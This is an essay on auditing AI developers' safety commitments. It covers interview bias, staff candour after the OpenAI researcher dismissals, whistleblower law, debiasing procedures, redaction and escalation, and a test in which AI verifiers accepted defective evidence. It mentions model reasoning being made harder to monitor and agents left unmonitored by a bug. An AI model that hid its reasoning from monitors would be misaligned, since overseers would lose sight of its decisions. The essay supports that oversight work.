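Preparing for an interview distorts the audit when it makes it harder for the auditor to find out what happened. An engineer who checks her calendar beforehand will give more accurate dates. But if six engineers all use the same unusual phrase about "repeat runs", they are probably repeating a shared answer. The auditor can ask each of them what they read beforehand and who briefed them. These are fair questions that honest staff can answer easily.

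Repairs made before a visit are harder to judge because they may be the audit's most useful result. A company that discovers its logs are incomplete and fixes them in the week before the auditor arrives is safer than it was. But its commitment covered the whole year, so the auditor should ask for a list of recent changes and judge the earlier months separately. Some improvements also last only as long as the visit. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), by Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena, found that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted while inspectors were in the building died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but the hospitals had no warning of the exact date, and a company with a month's notice could change much more.

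Managers may be able to hide a problem most effectively by choosing whom the auditor interviews. Suppose 12 people worked on a pathogen test and three of them know that it finished late. If the auditor picks four of the 12 at random, and each person who knows has a 50 per cent chance of telling him, he has a 43 per cent chance of hearing about it. If a manager sits in and each person's chance of telling him falls to 10 per cent, the auditor's chance of hearing about it also falls to about 10 per cent. Interviewing all 12 in front of the manager would raise it only to 27 per cent, which is still lower than with four private interviews. If the managers choose four people who don't know, his chance is zero, however honest those four are.

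The same figures show how little an auditor learns when nobody mentions a problem. From the log, the auditor put the probability of a missed deadline at 33 per cent. Four private interviews in which nobody mentions lateness should lower it to about 22 per cent, and four supervised ones only to 31 per cent.

American securities rules give financial auditors some legal help by forbidding directors and officers of listed companies to mislead them, including by leaving out facts whose omission makes other statements misleading. A similar rule for AI audits would let managers prepare as much as they liked, but would make selective answers risky for the person giving them.

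### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to it.

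The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, a news site reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the three outside investigators, and METR has since hired him. He denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

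| | Reason the researcher reports hearing from OpenAI | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | OpenAI had allowed him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from it first |
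| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints OpenAI's full statement, which says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal,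 but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. It looks suspicious that OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers on one day, weeks after a damaging outside report. But people who campaigned for readable reasoning and often talked to outside researchers would also be obvious suspects in a leak about that subject. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though a company with good grounds might stay silent to protect its secrets or its former employees' privacy. The disappearing messages might have cleared the researchers or incriminated them. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it is common enough there that using it is only weak evidence of guilt.

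OpenAI's later assurances are also weak evidence. The researchers wrote to its leaders asking the company to keep its promise of embedded auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let staff talk openly with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

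An auditor has to take the dismissals into account even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Wang fears that staff will now be afraid to be candid with auditors, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is secondhand and he is a party to the dispute, so it is limited evidence of how common the fear is. The fear is plausible, though, because staff who don't know why the three were fired can't tell which conversations are safe. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, a request that makes sense whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is correct.

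On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They asked for answers by November 13 and for a promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Three days after that deadline, OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors. Under the agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

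The list may protect trade secrets, but the rule about unlisted employees is a serious flaw. The person with the most to tell may be someone the company did not select, and that person can't approach Apollo in confidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's control over whom assessors meet. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

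### Making it safer to speak

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. As enacted in 2025, it forbids developers from punishing them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

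These laws have a gap for auditors. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but it doesn't list private auditors. An engineer who tells the Attorney General about a late pathogen test therefore has clearer protection than one who answers an auditor's question about it. Legislators who require audits could add auditors to the list.

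A company can give staff a written right to speak to auditors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, UA.News reports, but it excludes some categories, including model architectures, because it considers them likely to leak. Staff at least know what they can't share. But some OpenAI researchers were worried about new architectures that might hide a model's reasoning, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not fully explain it to METR. A stronger policy would let staff describe excluded subjects to one or two auditors with special clearance. The company should also promise not to try to find out who spoke.

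METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters. Privacy works best when the auditor chooses the interviewees and speaks to everyone on a team for about the same length of time, because managers then can't tell who said anything useful. Asking for volunteers, as METR did at Anthropic in 2025, is easier but attracts people who are unusually loyal or unusually unhappy. An auditor can also read messages that staff wrote to each other before anyone was preparing for an audit. Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels among the things evaluators could have access to. However, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack.

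Readers of an audit should know if the company refused an interview. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets a useful precedent. Transluce, one of the four assessors, will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Anonymous surveys reach more people than interviews, but people may not trust a promise of anonymity. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), by Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues, tested a better guarantee at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In phone surveys about harassment, the researchers automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290 per cent and reports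 of threats by 45 per cent. Removing the names of workers' teams made no significant difference by itself.

An auditor could ask 200 employees whether they know of a safety test that finished after its deadline, and record "yes" for a random 20 per cent whatever they answer. If 30 per cent of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share is:

(0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 12.5%

If a manager obtained the list, any given "yes" would have only a 42 per cent chance of being genuine. The auditor can use the method to estimate how widespread a problem is, but not to find out which test was late, so he still needs somebody to talk to him. The method is also of little use in a team of five, where random answers would obscure the real ones.

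### Checking what an informant says

An employee who does speak may be wrong. She may have seen only part of a test, or be repeating what a colleague told her. She may also want to damage a rival team or win a dispute about her dismissal, and a manager who denies the breach usually has a motive too. A personal motive is a reason to check the employee's account carefully, but people with grudges sometimes know about real breaches.

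The auditor should first ask an employee what she saw herself and what she heard from others. If three people heard the story from the same engineer, they count as one source. The auditor can then look for a detail that would have left a record. If the employee remembers that the test stopped on Friday night because a disk was full, there may be an error report, a repair request or a message from someone looking for help that night. Finding one supports her account much more than a second person's general impression would. If the disk had plenty of space that night, she is probably mistaken.

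The auditor has to check the employee's allegation without exposing her. If he asked for only the disk reports from that Friday, her manager would know that somebody had talked, and perhaps who. Asking for all the error reports from five releases takes longer but hides which release he is interested in. Before publishing, he should put the allegation to the company, without any details that would identify her, because the company may have an innocent explanation.

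When an employee with direct knowledge describes a late test, the company denies it, and no record survives either way, the auditor can report all of this. The verdict on that commitment would be "cannot be determined", but readers would know about the disagreement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from those of employees. Evaluators should be able to publish disagreements among employees too. Apollo's terms at OpenAI would not let it publish such an account unless OpenAI confirmed it.

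## Procedures that reduce distortion, and the evidence for them

Auditors who know they may be biased usually resolve to be careful, but this hardly helps. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite results. Students told to be as objective and unbiased as possible favoured the study they agreed with about as much as students given no such instruction. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its result had been the reverse, and their bias largely disappeared.

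A useful procedure therefore has to change what auditors do, or the order in which they do it. The table shows where six procedures would fit into the audit of the pathogen test.

| Stage | Procedure | Distortion it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Fix the criteria and the sample | Adjusting the standard to suit the evidence |
| Reading evidence | Record findings before learning the company's explanation or reputation | Seeing what one expects to see |
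| Grading | Have a second person grade the evidence without seeing the first grade | Deferring to a colleague |
| Reaching a verdict | Argue for the opposite verdict | Overlooking evidence for the other side |
| Drafting | Report facts, confidence and intent separately, and record dissent | Letting suspicion colour the facts; pretending to agree |
| Reply and publication | Let the company correct facts but not conclusions | Softening the report under pressure |

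Almost all the tests of these procedures come from psychology, medicine, forensic science and intelligence work, not from audits of AI developers.

### Fixing the criteria and the sample

Before asking for any records, the auditor should write down what counts as running the test, how long a delay would be a material deviation, which releases he will examine, and how he will treat missing files. If he sets the acceptable delay only after seeing that a third of the pathogen questions were run four days after release, he may base it on his opinion of the company.

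*Constructed Criteria* (2005), by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, describes an experiment in which participants chose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate had street experience and the other had a better education. Participants tended to rate whichever qualification the man had as more important. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning about the candidates, the preference for the man disappeared.

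Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Registration left researchers less room to choose whichever outcome looked best, but other things also changed over those decades, so it may not explain the whole drop.

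Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before an AI audit. They also want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. An auditor can do both by dating and explaining every change to the plan, and by reporting planned checks separately from later ones. The company should see the criteria but not which items the auditor will sample. A regulator could hold a sealed copy of the full plan so that nobody can rewrite it later.

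### Reading the evidence before the explanation

*Sequential unmasking* is a forensic procedure in which examiners receive information in stages and record their conclusions at each stage. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA analysis in 2008. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile, because the profile could influence the analyst's interpretation of an unclear sample.

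Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian tested the effect of withholding case information in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011). Two analysts in a real rape case knew that another suspect had implicated a man, and they concluded that his DNA could be in the sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. One agreed with the original conclusion, four found the data inconclusive, and 12 excluded the man. The study used a single difficult sample and did not test revealing information in stages.

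A fingerprint study offers evidence on the order of reading. Bradford Ulery and colleagues asked 170 examiners to mark the details of a fingerprint before and after seeing the print they were to compare it with (*Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*, 2015). In 90 per cent of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or removed details after seeing the second print. Many of these changes may have been improvements. But in the one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching details during the comparison, which nobody could have noticed without the earlier record.

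The auditor of the pathogen test could read the log first and write, "40 of 120 questions ran on the Friday after release. The log doesn't show whether they had run before." He would then open the letter in which these runs are described as repeats, and finally the file on the company's earlier audits. He may revise his opinion at each step without deleting what he wrote. Learning the company's reputation last also makes it harder to count the same suspicion twice.

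To release evidence to evaluators in the right order, the team needs a case manager who sees all of it and does not grade. The order is easy to control for a file of documents, but almost impossible to control for evaluators who work in the company's offices and hear its explanations informally. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded with the developer should periodically review the findings, mainly to limit the effects of familiarity. These reviewers could also read the key records without the company's explanations.

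### A second reader who has not seen the first grade

Reviewers who can see a colleague's conclusion tend to check whether it is defensible, which is easier than reaching their own. In *Cognitive Biases in the Peer Review of Bullet and Cartridge Case Comparison Casework* (2020), Erwin Mattijssen and colleagues compared reviews of real firearms cases in which the second examiner either had or had not seen the first examiner's conclusion. Second examiners disagreed more than three times as often when they had not seen it. This suggests that much of the agreement is deference when reviewers can see the first conclusion, though the study doesn't show who was right in each case.

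*Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery and colleagues, 2011) reports a test in which 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints for which the correct answers were known. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of the pairs from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5 per cent of the pairs from the same person. Because examiners saw overlapping sets of prints, the researchers could work out that a blind second reading would have caught every false match and most of the false exclusions.

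A second reader helps less if both readers tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for AI reviewers that also works for people. If each reader misses a breach with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

Chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two readers each miss 20 per cent of breaches, they will both miss 4 per cent when their errors are unrelated, but 12 per cent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. An audit team should therefore pair people with different training, such as a lawyer and a model tester, provided both can understand the evidence. It should also publish how often they agreed. If two competent readers disagree about a quarter of the commitments, the commitments or the criteria are probably badly worded, and averaging the grades would hide this problem.

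### Arguing for the opposite verdict

The instruction that worked on the students also worked on professionals. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked 60 German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks (*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, 2000). The experts who heard the higher price valued the car about 1,040 marks higher on average. When the researchers also asked for reasons why the price they had mentioned might be wrong, the gap shrank to about 350 marks.

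Asking auditors for too many reasons against their verdict can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways an event might have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than those who listed two. Finding ten was hard, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable. An auditor should write down only two or three good reasons for the opposite verdict.

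Appointing a colleague to argue against the draft verdict is a common alternative, but Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that someone who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than someone assigned to disagree. If a member of the team already doubts the verdict, she should be the one to argue against it.

#### Accountability to an unknown audience

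People also think more carefully when they expect to justify a judgement to someone whose opinion they can't guess. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Philip Tetlock had participants read evidence from a murder case in different orders. They gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, unless they knew before reading that they would have to explain their verdict. Telling them only after they had read the evidence did not reduce the bias.

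Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed later experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability helps mainly when people learn of it in advance, when they don't know the audience's views, and when the audience cares about how they reached the judgement. If people know what the audience thinks, they often just move towards its view. This is a problem for auditors who know they will present their verdict to the client. It would be better to tell auditors at the outset that they will be questioned about their reasoning by a reviewer whom the oversight body will name later.

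Accountability does not correct every bias. Jane Kennedy's *Debiasing the Curse of Knowledge in Audit Judgment* (1995) reports that it did not help people set aside their knowledge of how a case had ended, but asking them to explain how it might have ended differently did. This makes sense because accountability makes people try harder, which can correct laziness but can't make them forget an outcome.

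#### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) is a more elaborate way to consider the alternatives. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. He then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. For the pathogen test, the table might look like this:

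| Evidence | All questions ran before release; some ran again | A third first ran after release | The log's clock is wrong; nothing ran late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report dated the Friday before release | Consistent | Consistent, if somebody misdated it or wrote it too early | Consistent |
| A third of the questions logged after release | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| No log from before release | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
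| Letter saying the late runs were repeats | Consistent | Consistent, if the letter is false | Inconsistent |

The exercise is useful here because it shows how little most of the evidence helps to distinguish between the explanations. The letter is evidence against a faulty clock, since the company admits that the late runs took place. But the table can't separate the first two explanations, because it lists no evidence against either. It also leaves out the strength of the evidence. Late runs of exactly a third of the questions would be more common at a company that missed its deadline, yet both columns are marked "consistent".

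Trials of analysis of competing hypotheses have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues tested the method on 24 people and found that it reduced bias only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work without it. Those trained in it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

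*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not make analysts more accurate. Accuracy improved when the researchers adjusted the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across several analysts. An audit team could adopt this with less effort than ACH by having each member write down a probability of breach before anyone speaks. The ACH table is still useful as a checklist of what further evidence would help, but not as a way to calculate the verdict.

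### Separating facts, confidence and intent

An audit report should put each finding, the degree of confidence in it, and any accusation on separate lines. A sentence such as "the company very likely rushed out the model and hid the late tests" combines all three. A reader can't tell whether "very likely" applies to the finding or the accusation, and the company can't correct the claim that the tests were late without also arguing about its honesty.

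Words alone are a poor way to express confidence. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how readers interpret sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent, but readers typically took it to mean much less, even when they could consult the definition. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers. An auditor could write that a commitment was "probably kept (60 to 80 per cent)", provided he makes clear that the range is his judgement and not a measurement.

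Recording dissent may make team members more willing to raise objections, since they expect to see them in print, and may show readers that the verdict was close. There is good evidence that disagreement itself helps groups make better decisions. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision that they could get right only by pooling what each member knew (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006). Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate. The study did not test whether publishing a dissent has the same effect.

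A public summary can also omit or weaken a dissent recorded in the full report. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the classified American estimate set out its objections. On one important piece of evidence, a purchase of aluminium tubes, the public version stated only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes' purpose. An audit summary should therefore list every verdict on which the team was divided and give the reason in a sentence.

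### The company's right of reply

The company should see the draft audit report and respond to it before publication. Auditors make mistakes, and often only the company can spot them. For example, it may know that the log uses London time, or that the "second model" in the auditor's list is a copy of the first. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies set opportunities to correct facts, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. They also recommend documenting the replies, including them in the final record where appropriate, and taking unresolved disputes to arbitration.

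The difficulty is telling a company's corrections from its attempts to soften the report. If the company proves that the release was at noon, not nine, the auditor should change the time. If it asks to replace "after release" with "around the time of release", the auditor should refuse, because the original is more exact. If it asks to call a deviation "minor", the auditor should publish that as the company's opinion, because it concerns the verdict. UMass Chan Medical School draws a similar line in its scheme for assessing medical AI. Applicants may check a draft for accuracy on details such as the system's version and the test conditions, but their review doesn't change the criteria or give them control over the ratings.

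A company's reply to a draft audit report can bias the report even if every correction in it is true. If a draft has 40 verdicts, including two wrong passes and two wrong fails, the company will point out the wrong fails but has no reason to mention the wrong passes. Once the auditor corrects the fails, both remaining errors favour the company. To balance this, a second reader should recheck a random sample of the passes while the company checks the fails. The auditor should also publish every change made between the draft and the final report, with the reason for each.

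### Redaction, publication and escalation

A company can weaken a report without altering a word of its conclusions by removing the evidence for them. Charnock and colleagues propose terms to prevent this in embedded assessments:

- The developer may remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and never a finding because it is unfavourable.
- The evaluators keep editorial control, and state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.
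- They publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including the limits of their work and any recommendations the developer has not yet dealt with.
- The developer publishes its own response, with a timetable for what it will do and reasons for what it won't.

The quarterly timetable matches the default schedule in California's SB 53 for developers to report the risks of using their models internally. Quarterly would be too frequent for a full compliance audit, but an auditor could use each quarter to update the verdicts on promises that depend on a new release.

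"Narrow" is the hardest of these terms to apply. The categories that Charnock and colleagues take from a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, include commercially sensitive information, and a company could claim that most of what it does falls under that description. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what developers regard as crucial secrets can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. An arbitrator with access to the unredacted text could settle such disputes.

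The negotiations of October 2026 show how much an evaluator's independence depends on its contract. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". According to two people who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5, though Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said that evaluators could disclose major redactions. A right of approval may be a reasonable way to train new evaluators, but a report written under it is not independent and should be labeled that way on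 its first page.

Companies can also limit a report before it is written, by restricting what evaluators see. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". A note about redactions won't reveal this, so auditors should also list refused requests, as Transluce plans to do. They should also tell readers which conclusions they can't check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed a conclusion. By contrast, according to Charnock and colleagues, METR's report on four companies notes that some supporting context is missing but does not mark every omission.

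Auditors sometimes find problems that need fixing before their report is finished. In METR's first embedded assessment, METR found a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix it. Charnock and colleagues propose three steps for escalating such findings. The evaluators would first tell a named senior employee, who is accountable for the response. If the problem is serious or remains unresolved, they would go to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, they would go to the government with a largely unredacted report.

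The last step is the most useful and the hardest to obtain, because a company that voluntarily invited evaluators may withdraw the invitation. Charnock and colleagues recommend the first two steps now and treat the third as an extension. They do not define what makes a concern serious enough to escalate. The company and the evaluators should agree on this before the work begins, and perhaps set a deadline for each step. They should also allow evaluators to skip steps when people are in immediate danger. The contract should preserve the evaluators' legal rights as whistleblowers.

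### AI tools as assistant reviewers

An AI developer produces far more records than people can read, so auditors will need AI tools. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, later wrote that the output of the tools his team used was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (Mother Jones). Auditors therefore need to decide which parts of their work they can safely hand over to these tools.

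A test from September 2026 gives a partial answer. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied AI agents that change the settings of computer networks. Before their system accepts that a change has worked, it collects a file of evidence, which a set of fixed rules and an AI verifier both examine. The researchers took six sound files and made four altered versions of each, with one visible defect per version:

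- The evidence was out of date.
- The output came from a command that nobody had declared.
- A later observation contradicted an earlier one.
- A summary was presented as raw data.

All four defects would matter in a compliance audit. The system's existing rules did not cover them, so the altered files passed those rules and only the verifiers could catch the defects. Two AI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged every file three times without knowing which were altered. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones. A simple rule checker, which the researchers had written for these four defects before the test, accepted all the sound files and rejected all the altered ones.

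The verifiers gave the same answer all three times for every file, so an auditor who reruns an AI tool to check its answer may get the same mistake again. The second model added nothing to the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

But the test is too narrow to settle whether AI tools can review evidence. It covered one technical field, six small tasks and two models smaller than the best available. Zhang and colleagues knew the four kinds of defect in advance and wrote the checker to find exactly those, so it would miss any other kind. They acknowledge this, and say that a fair test of an AI verifier's value would need unfamiliar evidence that requires interpretation. An AI tool might be able to find the one message among 50,000 in which an engineer jokes about a test that "finished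 in spirit", which nobody could write a simple rule to find.

Fixed rules suit anything an auditor can define exactly, such as whether each test began before the release. AI tools can search long records for leads, but a person should check the original record before relying on any of them. The auditor also needs to know what a tool did not read. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of web pages in which 74 records stopped at exactly the software's size limit. Each record was genuine but covered only part of a page. An AI assistant that stops halfway through a log without saying so creates the same problem, so it should report how much it read.

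To test how well a tool detects defects, auditors can plant altered records in copies of the files. But a tool that finds all 20 planted defects could still miss up to about 14 per cent of similar ones (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), and perhaps a much larger share of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

### What these procedures cost

The main burden is time. If a first review of 40 commitments takes six hours each, or 240 hours in total, a blind second reading of everything would add another 240 hours. Rereading only the ten vaguest commitments and eight others chosen at random would add 108. This is probably the best use of limited time, because vague wording leaves the most room for bias. Setting the criteria and writing down the findings before opening the letter adds almost no work.

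Withholding context can also cause mistakes. An auditor who doesn't know that the company moved its servers in March may think an ordinary gap in the logs is suspicious. Sequential unmasking provides the explanation later, so the auditor can correct the mistake, but by then they may have wasted days on the gap or become attached to their suspicion.

These forms, ranges and grades can make a guess look like a measurement, and a completed checklist may only show that someone filled it in at the last minute. Auditors are more honest when they give a range and explain it than when they give a single number.

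### A worked audit note

The pathogen audit could end with the following note. The company, the commitment and the figures are invented.

- Commitment: The company will run all 120 questions of its pathogen test on each new model before release.
- Finding: The company released the model on Monday, March 9. The surviving log begins that day and shows 40 questions running on Friday, March 13. The test report bears the date March 6. No surviving record shows whether the 40 questions had run before.
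- Confidence in the finding: High. Two reviewers read the log separately and recorded the same dates.
- Verdict: Cannot be determined.
- Confidence in the verdict: The probability of a breach is between 20 and 50 per cent. This range is the reviewers' judgement, not a measurement.
- Intent: No view. The reviewers have no evidence of what anyone at the company knew on March 9, and the verdict does not depend on it.
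- Company's reply: The company says that the 40 runs were repeats, but it has no record of the earlier ones. At its request, the auditor corrected the number of late questions from 41 to 40.
- Dissent: The second reviewer would have found the commitment broken, because she thinks a company that repeated questions would have kept the first results.
- Next step: The company will keep all test logs until the next audit. The auditor will treat another unexplained gap as evidence of a breach.
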